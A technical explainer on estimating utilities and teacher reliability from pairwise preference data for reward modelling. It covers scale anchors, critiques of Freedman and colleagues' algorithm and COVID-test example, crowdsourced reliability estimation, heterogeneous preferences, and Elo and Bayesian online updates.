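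When utility is a weighted sum of features, a learner can fix the unit by fixing the size of the weights. Suppose a paper's utility depends on its relevance and clarity, and the coefficients fitted to comparisons are 1.2 and 0.3, which are the weights multiplied by β. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which here gives β = 1.5 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Virk and colleagues fix the length of the weight vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Setting this length to one gives β = 1.24 and weights of 0.97 and 0.24. Relevance has four times the weight of clarity under both rules.

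The choice of rule affects the value of β and can change which of two teachers looks more reliable. A second teacher with coefficients of 0.8 and 0.8 would look more reliable than the first under the sum rule (β = 1.6) but less reliable under the length rule (β = 1.13). So a β obtained this way measures the teacher's reliability only if the size of the weights is actually known.

Virk and colleagues tested their method with wrong assumptions about the length of the weight vector. In simulated games where the true length was 5, they tried assumed lengths from 0.5 to 50. The estimated directions stayed accurate throughout. According to their analysis, the estimated size of the payoffs is off by the same factor as the assumed length.

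### Asking other kinds of question

The remaining anchors come from questions other than plain comparisons of two items. One option is to ask about a single item, such as whether a paper is worth skimming and whether it is worth reading closely. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study such ratings in a model where each item's utility varies around a mean r with a standard deviation s. Comparisons alone determine neither the zero of the utility scale nor a common factor that multiplies every r and s. The paper proves that ratings against two known thresholds determine both.

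Suppose the thresholds are at 4 and 7, and a paper passes the lower one 69.1% of the time and the higher one 15.9% of the time. On the normal curve, these percentages put the mean half a standard deviation above the lower threshold and one standard deviation below the higher. The thresholds are therefore 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives

s = (7 − 4) / 1.5 = 2, and r = 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5.

A single threshold would not be enough, because a mean of 5 with a standard deviation of 2 passes the lower threshold exactly as often as a mean of 6 with a standard deviation of 4. The thresholds must also stay fixed. If a professor becomes stricter during the term, the estimated utilities will fall even though the papers are as good as before. In the paper's own experiments, the labels come from the scores of another reward model or an AI judge, cut at two percentiles. The utilities therefore take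 their zero and unit from those scores, along with any bias.

Lotteries can measure the gaps between utilities without relying on the teacher's mistakes. The recommender can ask a professor to choose between a certain Benchmark paper and a lottery that yields an Application paper with probability q and a Theory paper otherwise. The two are equally good when 5 = 8q + 1 × (1 − q), or q = 4/7. If the recommender finds the q at which the professor switches, it knows that the gap between Benchmark and Theory is 4/7 of the gap between Application and Theory. This works even with Professor 3, whose ordinary comparisons reveal only the order. Professor 3 chooses the lottery 97% of the time when q is one percentage point above the switching point, so halving the range of q about seven times locates the switching point to within roughly a percentage point.

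Lotteries alone do not supply a zero or a unit, and they require the teacher to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, as expected utility theory prescribes. Helzner cites many experiments, beginning with Allais in 1953, in which people's choices between gambles depart from that pattern. Such a departure would shift the switching point and distort the ratio. Helzner proves that, with the endpoints fixed at 0 and 1, sufficiently varied lottery choices identify both the utilities and the agent's sensitivity. But in simulations that held the total number of choices fixed, adding lotteries narrowed the intervals for the utilities by less than 1%. The simulations did not select lotteries to be informative, so a search for the switching point might do much better.

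Money supplies a unit for utility directly. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026) consider an electricity operator that wants to know what it costs households to shift their heating or laundry to other hours. Suppose a household prefers schedule X to schedule Y with log-odds of 1.5, and offering it €2 to accept Y lowers the log-odds to 0.5. Then β is 0.5 per euro, and its original preference for X is worth 1.5/0.5 = €3.

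Landolt and colleagues suggest an even simpler test, in which the household chooses between two identical schedules with different payments. The log-odds are then β times the difference in payment. But few people would knowingly accept less money for the same thing, so this question would probably make almost everyone look perfectly consistent. Choices between different schedules with payments attached seem to be a better measure of how people err on the questions that matter. Both versions assume that utility rises in proportion to money, and that households do not exaggerate their costs to get paid more. The paper designs its payments to remove most of the incentive to exaggerate.

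A known payment helps only if it varies in a way that differences in utility could not explain. If the operator always paid €2 for Y, it could not separate the effect of the payment from the household's opinion of Y. Khorasani and colleagues prove a general version for a model that subtracts a known margin from each reward gap and then divides the result by the noise scale. The scale is identifiable exactly when no set of fixed bonuses, one per response, could reproduce all the margins. Such bonuses always exist for a single comparison of two different responses, but not for two comparisons of the same pair with different margins. Because most prompts in their training data have only one pair of responses, Khorasani and colleagues estimate the scale by pooling information across prompts, and they do not claim that the theorem covers this estimator.

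### Algorithm 1 and Theorem 4.2

Freedman and colleagues' simplest algorithm, Algorithm 1, uses two of these anchors together. It starts with the β of one chosen teacher and the limits of the utility scale, u_min and u_max. After a period of random pulls and questions, it computes its estimates in five lines:

- Line 13 estimates each arm's distribution from the share of pulls that yielded each item.
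- Line 14 estimates each preference probability from the share of wins.
- Line 15 converts the chosen teacher's probabilities into gaps, Δ(i, j) = −(1/β) ln(1/P(i over j) − 1), which is the log-odds divided by β.
- Line 16 finds the pair with the largest gap. Its better item is x and its worse item is y.
- Line 17 sets U(y) to u_min and every other utility to U(i) = [u_max/(u_max − u_min)] × Δ(i, y) + u_min.

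With exact probabilities from Professor 4, line 15 gives the correct gaps of 3, 4 and 7, and line 16 picks Application as x and Theory as y. But line 17 then multiplies the gaps by 8/7. It gives Benchmark a utility of 5.57 instead of 5, and Application 9 instead of 8. In general, it gives the best item u_max + u_min, which is correct only if u_min is zero. The corrected formula is

U(i) = u_min + (u_max − u_min) × Δ(i, y) / Δ(x, y).

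This returns 8, 5 and 1. Because β cancels in the ratio, the algorithm no longer needs it. Alternatively, the algorithm can keep β and use U(i) = u_min + Δ(i, y), which does not need u_max. A program that has β, u_min and u_max can check them for consistency. If Δ(x, y) is far from u_max − u_min after many answers, at least one of the inputs is wrong.

In the conference example the mistake is harmless, because it stretches all gaps by the same factor and ICLR still ranks first. The mistake matters when the utilities are negative, as they would be if they measured costs. Subtracting 9 from every utility gives −1 for Application, −4 for Benchmark and −8 for Theory, which should not change the ranking. But the factor in line 17 becomes −1/7, and the algorithm estimates −9, −8.57 and −8 instead. This reverses the order, and the algorithm recommends AAAI, the worst of the three conferences.

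The proof of Theorem 4.2, the convergence guarantee, is sound for the arm distributions, since the algorithm pulls every arm infinitely often and the shares converge. The shares of wins and the gaps in line 15 converge for the same reason. But the proof refers to Algorithm 1 for the last step, so the theorem holds for the utilities only if u_min is zero or line 17 is corrected.

The corrected version also needs conditions that the theorem does not state. Some item must have utility u_min, and if the formula uses u_max, another must have utility u_max. The paper's definition only requires utilities to lie between these limits. The chosen teacher must have a positive β. The random rule that picks questions must cover every pair, because line 15 uses each pair's own share of wins and never adds log-odds along a chain of pairs.

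Convergence can also be very slow. The experiments with this algorithm used Professor 2, whose β is 0.01, and allowed up to 200 steps of exploration. If half of those steps are questions, each pair gets about 33 answers and its log-odds have a standard error of 0.35. Dividing by 0.01 gives a standard error of 35 in the gap, but the largest gap in the example is 7. The paper nevertheless reports that the algorithm recommended the best conference about twice as often as random recommendations would, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

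The table below lists the assumptions that can fill the gaps left by comparison data. All of them except the thresholds and the lottery switching points also rely on the logistic choice model.

| Assumption | What it identifies | What goes wrong if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The compared pairs link all items | Positions of all items on one scale | Each unlinked group has its own free zero |
| A reference item is zero, or utilities sum to zero | The zero, by convention | Gaps stay right, but absolute levels mean nothing |
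| β is known | All gaps | All gaps are wrong by one factor; order and ratios survive |
| One gap is known | β and all other gaps | All gaps are wrong by one factor, and β by its inverse |
| Some items have the known lowest and highest utilities | The zero, all gaps and β | A range that is too wide stretches the gaps and lowers β |
| The weights have a known sum or length | β and the size of the weights | The size is wrong, but the relative weights survive |
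| Two rating thresholds are known and stable | Each item's mean utility and its spread | Changes in strictness look like changes in utility |
| The teacher judges lotteries by expected utility | Ratios between gaps, even if the teacher never errs | The ratios themselves are distorted |
| Utility is proportional to money, and answers are honest | β and all gaps in units of money | Gaps depend on the amounts offered, or on what the teacher hopes to gain |
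| A prior describes β and the utilities | A best guess along the ridge | The error remains however many answers arrive |

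## Estimating how reliable each of several teachers is

One teacher's answers cannot separate β from the unit of utility. But teachers who share utilities also share the unknown unit, so a learner can compare their reliabilities without an anchor. Suppose Professors 2 and 4 both compare Application with Benchmark papers, and the recommender knows their preference probabilities exactly. The log-odds are 0.03 for Professor 2 and 1.5 for Professor 4. Each figure is the professor's β multiplied by the same utility gap, so dividing one by the other shows that Professor 4's β is 50 times Professor 2's.

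### One pair for every teacher

Freedman and colleagues state this method as Theorem 6.1. If P is the probability that a teacher picks the worse of two items, the theorem estimates β as ln(1/P − 1). This is the log-odds of picking the better item, which equals β times the utility gap in the choice model. The estimate is therefore off by a factor equal to the gap, which is the same for every teacher who compares this pair. If the gap is known, dividing by it gives β. With the true gap of 3, the professors' values become 0.01 and 0.5.

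Every teacher has to compare the same pair. If Professor 2 compared Application with Theory instead, the log-odds would be 0.07, and Professor 4 would seem only 21 times as reliable. The recommender could correct this if Professor 4 had compared both pairs, because the ratio of Professor 4's log-odds, 3.5 to 1.5, equals the ratio of the two gaps.

The method is impractical for Professor 3, who almost never errs, and for very weak teachers such as Professor 2. Measuring Professor 2's log-odds of 0.03 with a standard error of 10% of that value would take about 444,000 answers.

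Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated teachers, with β values of 0.01 and 1.0. In each of 100 runs, a program took random actions for 1,000 steps, estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger one was 1.0. The mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. But the rescaling removes all error from the stronger teacher's estimate, provided that estimate is the larger of the two. If 0.061 is an average over both teachers, the weaker teacher's mean squared error was about 0.12, which means a typical error of 0.35 for a true value of 0.01. Assuming that the weaker teacher guesses at random would have given an error of only 0.01. Treating the teachers as equals would have produced a mean squared error of 0.49, so the estimates were accurate enough to distinguish the two teachers but not to measure how weak the weaker one was.

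### Three COVID-19 tests and a missing division

In the paper's vaccine example, the teachers are a symptom survey, an antigen test and an RT-PCR test. The items are patients' symptoms: none (utility 8), cough (3) and fever (0.5). Freedman and colleagues calculate each test's β from its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, which they take from three medical studies. They treat the sensitivity as the probability that the test ranks a healthy patient (utility 8) above an infected one (0.5). By Theorem 6.1, β is then the log-odds of the sensitivity, divided by the utility difference of 7.5.

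The values in the paper appear to be the log-odds without the division.

| Test | Reported β | Sensitivity if β is the plain log-odds | Sensitivity if β already includes the division | Reported β divided by 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.36 | 59% | 94% | 0.05 |
| Antigen | 1.32 | 79% | 99.995% | 0.18 |
| RT-PCR | 2.54 | 93% | 99.9999995% | 0.34 |

The sensitivities in the third column are plausible, but those in the fourth are not, since the RT-PCR test would have to miss only about one infection in 190 million. The experiments nevertheless combine the reported values with utilities 7.5 apart, so the simulated tests have the accuracies in the fourth column. In the simulation, even the survey, the cheapest and least accurate of the three, is about as accurate as the RT-PCR test should be. The reported values would be correct if utilities ran from 0 to 1, the scale that the theorem's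 proof uses.

The test prices contain a similar slip. The paper gives the multiplier for dollar prices as 0.05, but it lists the cost of a $62 RT-PCR test as 0.31, which is 0.005 times the price.

The probability should also depend on the test's specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, and not only on its sensitivity. Suppose a learner tests one infected and one healthy patient, picks the one who tests negative, and tosses a coin if the results are the same. The learner's chance of being right is the average of the test's sensitivity and specificity. With an antigen test that has 79% sensitivity and perfect specificity, the learner would be right 89.5% of the time. The test's log-odds would then be 2.14 instead of 1.32, and its β 0.29 instead of 0.18.

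### Estimating utilities and reliabilities together

Theorem 6.1 requires a pair whose order the learner already knows. Crowdsourcing platforms often test workers on such pairs, called gold-standard questions, but these cost money and are not always available. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates utilities and reliabilities together from ordinary comparisons. Its method relies on a pattern in the log-odds, which the professors' values illustrate.

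| Professor | Application over Benchmark | Benchmark over Theory | Application over Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 150 | 200 | 350 |

Each entry is the professor's β times the pair's utility gap, so every row is a multiple of every other row. Such a table has rank one, and very few parameters are needed to describe it. In the larger of the paper's two datasets, which has 4,091 workers and 9,150 items, 13,239 free parameters determine all 37 million independent log-odds. A worker therefore needs to answer only a small share of the possible questions, and the average worker in this dataset answered 61.

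Finding the most likely parameters is still difficult, because the unknowns multiply each other and the likelihood may have several peaks. Shejole and colleagues use expectation-maximization (EM), a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and updating the parameters as if those estimates were correct. They introduce one artificial hidden quantity per answer, chosen so that the logarithm of the likelihood becomes a quadratic function of each answer's log-odds. The maximum then has a simple formula when either the utilities or the βs stay fixed. Each round has four steps:

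1. For every answer, compute the log-odds η from the current estimates, and from them the weight κ = tanh(η/2)/(2η). The weight is 1/4 at η = 0 and shrinks as η moves away from zero.
2. Keep the utilities fixed and set each teacher's β to Σd / (2Σκd²). The sums run over the teacher's answers, and d is the utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one.
3. Keep the βs fixed and solve a system of linear equations for the utilities. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
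4. Shift the utilities so that they average zero, divide them by their root-mean-square size, and multiply every β by the same size to compensate.

For example, suppose Professor 4 picks Application over Benchmark in eight of ten comparisons, the utility gap stays fixed at 3, and the current β is 0.3. The magnitude of the log-odds is 0.9, so κ is 0.234. The sum of d is 8 × 3 − 2 × 3 = 18, and the new β is 18/(2 × 10 × 0.234 × 9) = 0.43. The next two rounds give 0.45 and 0.46, and the values approach 0.462, the same value Theorem 6.1 gives for eight wins in ten, ln(8/2)/3.

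Step 3 determines how much each teacher influences the utilities. Answers from a teacher with β near zero have almost no effect. A teacher with negative β tends to pick the worse item, so the algorithm counts that teacher's answers in reverse.

The fourth step fixes the zero and the unit of the utility scale by convention. It turns the utilities 8, 5 and 1 into 1.16, 0.12 and −1.28, and Professor 4's β of 0.5 into 1.43. The paper defines β as lying between −1 (an adversary) and 1 (an ideal worker), so this ordinary professor falls outside the permitted range. The range and the normalisation each fix the unit, and in general they cannot both hold. The program also applies a normal prior that pulls each β towards zero, so it treats a worker with few answers as mostly guessing.

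Each round raises the likelihood, so the algorithm approaches a point where small changes bring no improvement, though a better solution may exist elsewhere. The paper proves that steps 2 and 3 come close to their best possible result, but only for utilities between −0.1 and 0.1. For such utilities, with β at most 1, the log-odds of picking the better item never exceed 0.2, so no teacher picks it more than 55% of the time. Normalised utilities have a root-mean-square size of 1, far outside that range, so the case for the algorithm depends on its experimental results.

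### Results on faces and reading passages

In the larger dataset, crowdworkers judged which of two photographed faces was older, and the real ages of the people photographed give the correct order. In the smaller one, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of 472 passages by reading difficulty. Accuracy here is the share of item pairs that the estimated utilities put in the correct order.

| Method | Estimates reliability | Accuracy, faces | Accuracy, passages | Running time, faces |
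|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | No | 79.01% | 68.04% | 0.9 s |
| Crowd-BT | Yes | 79.17% | 70.02% | 138 s |
| HBTL | Yes | 79.20% | 69.53% | 83 s |
| Shejole and colleagues | Yes | 79.21% | 69.59% | 6.6 s |

Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) gives each worker a number q between 0 and 1. The worker follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q, and otherwise follows the same model with all utilities reversed. A worker with q = 0.9 therefore errs at least 10% of the time on even the easiest pair, whereas the error rate in the Boltzmann-rational model approaches zero as the difference in utility grows. HBTL (Jin et al., 2020) also uses the Boltzmann-rational model but fits it by small gradient steps, which explains why its results are so similar and its running time so much longer. FactorBT, another earlier model, allows for workers who react to irrelevant features such as an item's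 position on the screen.

Estimating reliability raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points on the faces and by 1.5 to 2 points on the passages. The gain on the faces was probably small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed gold-standard questions about faces with large age differences.

The benefit was larger when Shejole and colleagues added artificial bad workers to the face data. Some chose at random, some always chose the same side of the screen, and some deliberately gave the wrong answer. As the share of bad workers rose to 44.4%, the accuracy of the plain Bradley-Terry model fell substantially, while the accuracy of the methods that estimate reliability fell much less. But estimating reliability also requires data, and in simulations without adversaries, plain Bradley-Terry did better than these methods when answers were scarce, for example when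 500 workers gave four answers each.

### Honest teachers or saboteurs

Joint estimation also cannot determine the signs of the utilities and βs. Reversing all of them leaves their products unchanged, so both versions fit the answers equally well. Professor 4's choices fit utilities of 8, 5 and 1 with a β of 0.5. They also fit utilities of −8, −5 and −1 with a β of −0.5, which would make Professor 4 a saboteur who tends to pick the worse paper.

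Freedman and colleagues rule out the second version by requiring every β to be zero or positive. A model that allows for saboteurs needs a different assumption. It is enough to have one trusted teacher or one pair whose order is known. Without either, the learner can assume that honest teachers outweigh saboteurs. Shejole and colleagues start every worker at β = 0.8, so the first round treats every answer as honest and the majority determines the direction of the utilities. If two saboteurs with β = −0.5 joined Professor 4, this rule would reverse the utilities. The recommender would then rank Theory papers highest, recommend AAAI, and classify Professor 4 as the saboteur.

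The experiments with added workers do not test this failure, because the bad workers never reach half of the total. In other simulations, the paper draws β evenly from −1 to 1, so about half of the workers are adversaries and the majority can be either reliable or adversarial, yet the paper reports high accuracy. It also reports the same accuracy whether the workers start at a positive β or at the corresponding negative one, and attributes this to the symmetry of the likelihood. But symmetry alone would reverse the ranking from the negative start, giving an accuracy of about 21% on the faces instead of 79%. The experiments must have used some further rule to choose the sign.

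### Error and disagreement

An honest teacher with opposite tastes can also get a negative β, and a careful teacher with somewhat different tastes can get a low one. Suppose a fifth professor has a β of 0.5, like Professor 4, but thinks the student should value Application papers at 6, Benchmark papers at 8 and Theory papers at 1. This professor's log-odds for the three pairs in the table above are −1, 3.5 and 2.5. If the recommender assumes utilities of 8, 5 and 1 and fits a β to many of this professor's answers, spread evenly over the pairs, it gets 0.27, so the professor appears about half as reliable as Professor 4 despite being equally consistent.

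This mistake could reduce the influence of people with minority views. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β may correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system may then consult some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates for such bias and putting fairness constraints on whom the system asks.

If the learner knows who gave each answer, it can tell error from disagreement. A careless teacher with the usual utilities has log-odds that are proportional to the other teachers' but closer to zero. The fifth professor's log-odds are not proportional to Professor 4's, because they have the opposite sign for one pair and the same sign for the other two.

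### What anonymous answers hide

Many learners receive answers without knowing who gave them. If people's utilities differ, even unlimited anonymous answers may not reveal which of two items has the higher average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two chatbot responses. Most people slightly prefer response 2, but one in ten finds it offensive. The last row of the table adds a second population, in which everyone agrees. All teachers have a β of 1.

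| Population | Share | Utility of response 2 minus response 1 | Chance of picking response 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided, majority | 90% | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| Divided, minority | 10% | −10.5 | 0.003% |
| Divided, everyone | 100% | −0.6 on average | 56.0% |
| United | 100% | 0.24 | 56.0% |

If a different, randomly chosen person answers each time, both populations pick response 2 in 56.0% of comparisons. The learner therefore cannot distinguish them, although response 1 has the higher average utility in the divided population and response 2 in the united one. This happens because the link function flattens out, so a person who dislikes response 2 intensely and a person who dislikes it half as much both reject it almost every time.

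Two groups of equal size cannot produce such a reversal for a single pair, because their pooled probability exceeds one half exactly when their average gap is positive. However, the pooled probability does not determine the size of that average gap. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves this by comparing two populations that both pick item b over item a two thirds of the time. In the first, everyone has a utility gap of ln 2, or 0.69, in favour of b. In the second, half of the people have a gap of ln κ and the other half a gap of ln((κ + 4)/(2κ − 1)), which gives a pooled probability of 2/3 for every value of κ. With κ = 1,000, the gaps are 6.91 and −0.69, and their average is 3.11. With κ = 1,000,000, the average is 6.56. Since κ can be arbitrarily large, any method that estimates average utilities from such data can be wrong by any amount.

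Shirali and colleagues prove a broader result about algorithms whose required number of answers may depend on the average utilities but not on how opinions vary around them. No such algorithm can do better than chance at ranking items by average utility for every possible population. One of their proofs starts with any population, multiplies everyone's utilities by a factor γ, and adds indifferent people until the original members make up 1/γ of the total. The average utilities stay the same, but the answers get closer to coin tosses as γ grows. For example, if everyone has a utility gap of 2, the better item wins 88% of comparisons. If 10% have a gap of 20 and the rest are indifferent, it wins 55%, and if 1% have a gap of 200, it wins 50.5%.

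Every possible ranking can be hidden in this way. The algorithm would have to produce each one with better-than-chance probability when given nearly random answers, and those probabilities would add up to more than one.

The proof relies on people with extremely strong preferences, so knowing a limit on how strong preferences are can help. If the learner knows that nobody's gap exceeds 3 in either direction, a pooled share above about 56.3% guarantees that the winning item also has the higher average utility. If gaps can be as large as 10.5, as in the chatbot example, the share has to exceed about 75%.

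A learner that fits one Bradley-Terry model to the pooled answers of all the teachers ranks items by their average win rate, which depends on the alternatives each item was compared with. Procaccia and colleagues describe a population of three groups in which item a ranks first among a, b and c, but item b ranks first once an exact copy of c is added. Shirali and colleagues looked for such changes in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, using utilities they had estimated for different groups of respondents. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the ranking by win rate for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

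With more items, the pooled answers can contain some evidence of separate groups. Suppose half of the people see a gap of 2 between items 1 and 2 and another gap of 2 between items 2 and 3, while the other half are indifferent. The pooled log-odds are 0.80 for each of these two pairs. A single Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict 1.60 for items 1 and 3, but the pooled value is 1.05. According to Fang and colleagues, mixtures of Bradley-Terry models are not identifiable in general. But when there are exactly two groups and at least five items, and people compare every pair, the pooled probabilities almost always determine both groups' utilities. The impossibility results cover other cases, in which there can be any number of groups or there is only one pair of items. The method needs the right number of groups and the right link function, since a wrong link function can also keep the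 log-odds from adding up.

### What labelled answers restore

If each answer is labeled with the person's group, the learner can estimate each group's utilities separately and average them. In the chatbot example, the majority's log-odds are 0.5 and the minority's are −10.5, so the weighted average is −0.6 and the learner correctly ranks response 1 first.

In practice, the minority's strong dislike is hard to measure because a member picks response 2 only once in about 36,000 comparisons. After 100 answers, all for response 1, smoothing with half a win gives log-odds of −5.3 and an average of −0.08, so response 1 still comes first, but narrowly.

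A much weaker kind of label records only that two answers came from the same person. In the united population, someone who answers the question twice picks response 2 both times with probability 0.56², or 31.4%. In the divided population the probability is 34.9%, because most people who pick it once belong to the group that likes it. We can therefore detect disagreement between people from pairs of answers, provided that people do not remember their first answer and repeat it.

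Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to estimate how much utility gaps vary between people, and correct the pooled estimate accordingly. In their simulation with three groups, the correction moved the result towards the correct average. But its underlying approximation works only when the variation is modest. In the chatbot example, the correction would change the estimated gap from 0.24 to 0.28, further from the true average of −0.6.

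A third option is to put every question to one member of each group and keep only the unanimous answers. If the groups are equally large and have gaps d₁, d₂ and so on, the odds that a unanimous answer favours response 2 are

e^(d₁) × e^(d₂) × … = e^(d₁ + d₂ + …).

The log-odds of the unanimous answers are therefore the sum of the gaps, and dividing by the number of groups gives the average gap. A panel representing the divided population would need nine members of the majority and one of the minority. Its unanimous answers would favour response 1 by about 403 to 1 (e⁶), which corresponds to the correct average gap of −0.6. But the panel would be unanimous on only about one question in 6,400.

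Shirali and colleagues prove that some of this waste is unavoidable in direct alignment, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. With more than three groups, if a training objective of the type they study finds the correct average, it must ignore every question on which the groups disagree. Fitting one reward model per group and averaging the results uses all the answers, but requires training and storing several models.

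They also tested the unanimous method on a language model, Llama-3-8B, with three simulated groups who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. A reward model trained on anonymous answers matched the true average preference in 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous answers. The simulated groups answered each question repeatedly until they agreed, and the comparison doesn't count the discarded answers.

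All three kinds of label recover average utilities only if everyone has the same β. Suppose Anna prefers item 1 by 1 unit and has a β of 2, while Ben prefers item 2 by 1.5 units and has a β of 1. Their log-odds of choosing item 1 are 2 and −1.5. The average, 0.25, favours item 1 even though item 2 has the higher average utility, by 0.25 units, because Anna's more consistent answers look like stronger preferences. To correct this, the learner needs an anchor for each person, such as the amount of money that would make up for getting the less preferred item. This anchor works only if a euro is worth the same to both of them.

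## Updating the estimate after every answer

The methods described so far start from a finished set of answers. An online learner has to revise its utility estimates each time a teacher answers, because its next recommendation or question depends on them. It can refit the model to every stored answer, or it can use the new answer to adjust its current estimates and then discard it.

### Refitting to all the answers

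The standard fit, maximum likelihood, minimises the sum of −ln P(chosen item over rejected item) over all stored answers. With one teacher, the solution has a simple property: every item's number of wins equals the number that the fitted model predicts for it. Zermelo's 1929 paper turned this property into a procedure. It gives each item a strength, s(i) = exp(βU(i)), and repeatedly replaces it with

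s(i) = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [n(i, j) / (s(i) + s(j))],

where n(i, j) is the number of times the teacher compared i with j.

Suppose Professor 4 compares each pair 100 times. Application beats Benchmark 82 times and Theory 97 times, and Benchmark beats Theory 88 times. That makes 179 wins for Application, 106 for Benchmark and 15 for Theory. If all strengths start at 1, every denominator is 100, so the first round gives strengths of 1.79, 1.06 and 0.15. Their logarithms put Application 2.5 above Theory in log-odds, and further rounds raise this to 3.5. Fang and colleagues describe a rearrangement of the formula, published by Newman in 2023, that usually converges much faster. In this example, its first round gives 2.9 instead of 2.5. It should update the items one at a time, because updating them all at once can make the estimates diverge.

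A refit gives the same estimate whatever order the answers came in, but it can take a lot of computation. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* that one refit to T answers takes about T log T operations, so refitting after every answer takes about T² log T in total. This matters when nearly every comparison involves new items, as in language model training. With three paper types, the learner only needs the win counts for three pairs, so a refit after a million answers takes no more computation than one after a hundred.

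### One small step per answer

The Elo rule, which chess federations use to rate players, makes one small correction per answer instead. If a teacher picks i over j, and the current estimates gave that choice a probability of p, the learner sets

U(i) ← U(i) + ηβ(1 − p) and U(j) ← U(j) − ηβ(1 − p).

The step size η (eta) is a positive number that the learner chooses. The correction is proportional to 1 − p, so a more surprising answer changes the estimated utilities more. The rule is a gradient step, so it moves the estimated utilities in the direction that raises the probability of the latest answer fastest.

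Suppose the recommender currently estimates the utilities as 6 for Application, 5 for Benchmark and 1 for Theory, and Professor 4 picks Application over Benchmark. Under the model, this answer had a probability of 0.622. With η = 1, the correction is 0.5 × 0.378 = 0.19, which raises the estimate for Application to 6.19 and lowers the one for Benchmark to 4.81. This one answer changes the recommendation from ICML, which was ahead by 0.2, to ICLR, which is now ahead by 0.06.

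A step of this size is therefore risky but not unusual. In log-odds, the step size is ηβ² = 0.25. Chess ratings are log-odds multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so on that scale the step is 43 points. *CoArena* (2026), a system for rating AI agents from judges' comparisons, uses a step of 48 points for new agents and lowers it towards 12 as their comparisons accumulate. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) notes that people usually set the step by rule of thumb, and that values below 0.1 tend to work well.

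The result also depends on the order of the answers. If Professor 4 picks Application and then Benchmark, the estimate for Application goes from 6 to 5.86, but if the answers arrive in the opposite order, it ends at 5.92. For this reason *CoArena* publishes a full refit as the official rating, though it also displays the running value, which changes as soon as a judge votes.

With a fixed step, the estimates never settle. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, prove that their average over time nevertheless comes close to the true utilities. They take β as 1, assume that all N utilities lie between −M and M, and cap the estimates at those limits. After an initial period that they discard, the mean squared error of the averages over t answers is, with high probability, at most a constant times

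(e^(4M) / (λN)) × (η + (ln N)² / (λt)).

λ measures how well the compared pairs connect the items. The second term in the bracket shrinks as answers arrive, but the first is a bias that only a smaller step size η can reduce. For the whole error to fall in proportion to 1/t, η has to be set based on the expected number of answers. The resulting rate matches known guarantees for maximum likelihood, up to logarithmic factors, when the comparisons connect the items well.

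Elo's predicted win rates can be right on average even when the choice model is wrong. On the log-odds scale, each comparison changes an item's estimated utility by η times the difference between the result and the prediction, so these differences add up to the item's total change divided by η. If an item has moved by 3 over 1,000 comparisons with η = 0.1, its average prediction error is 3/(0.1 × 1,000), or 0.03. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) uses this argument to show that the predictions are right on average for every item that appears often, even if an adversary picks the comparisons, as long as the estimates stay bounded. This is a weak standard, because if an item beats half its opponents 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, predicting 60% for all of them would meet it.

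The rule also works poorly with very reliable teachers. If Professor 3, whose β is 50, made a rare mistake and picked Benchmark, the same step would lower Application's utility from 6 to −44.

### A Bayesian update

A Bayesian learner's corrections depend on how uncertain it is. It keeps a list of candidate utilities, each with a probability. After an answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by how likely the answer would be if that candidate were correct, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

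The table follows the same answer from Professor 4. The recommender knows that Benchmark papers are worth 5 and starts with five equally likely values for Application that average 6.

| Utility of Application | Probability before | Chance of the answer | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.182 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.378 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.622 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.818 | 0.28 |
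| 10 | 0.20 | 0.924 | 0.32 |

The average rises from 6 to 7.3, much more than the 0.19 change from the gradient step, because the recommender's estimate for Application was so uncertain. If Professor 4 gives the same answer again, the average rises by only another 0.8. The learner has to choose a prior instead of a step size.

Freedman and colleagues use such a grid in their main algorithm. Each candidate combines a set of utilities with a set of arm distributions. A recommended paper changes the probabilities of the distributions, and a professor's answer changes those of the utilities. The random rule that picks the pair doesn't affect the update, because it multiplies every candidate's probability by the same number. Freedman and colleagues deliberately keep the problem small enough for exact calculation. With 11 possible values per item, three items need 1,331 candidates, but ten items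 need about 26 billion.

Their planner therefore represents its beliefs by particles, candidates drawn at random from the prior. The learner reweights them in the same way. This fails when the answers become much more informative than the prior. If the answers narrow each utility to a tenth of its original range, about ten of 10,000 particles remain plausible for three items, but for ten items the learner would need ten billion particles to expect one plausible particle. Drawing new particles near the surviving ones helps, but makes the result more approximate.

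Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, use grids and particles to estimate sports players' skill as it changes over time. Before processing each result, their method widens the beliefs about both players' skill to allow for changes since each last played. A learner could do the same for a teacher whose preferences drift.

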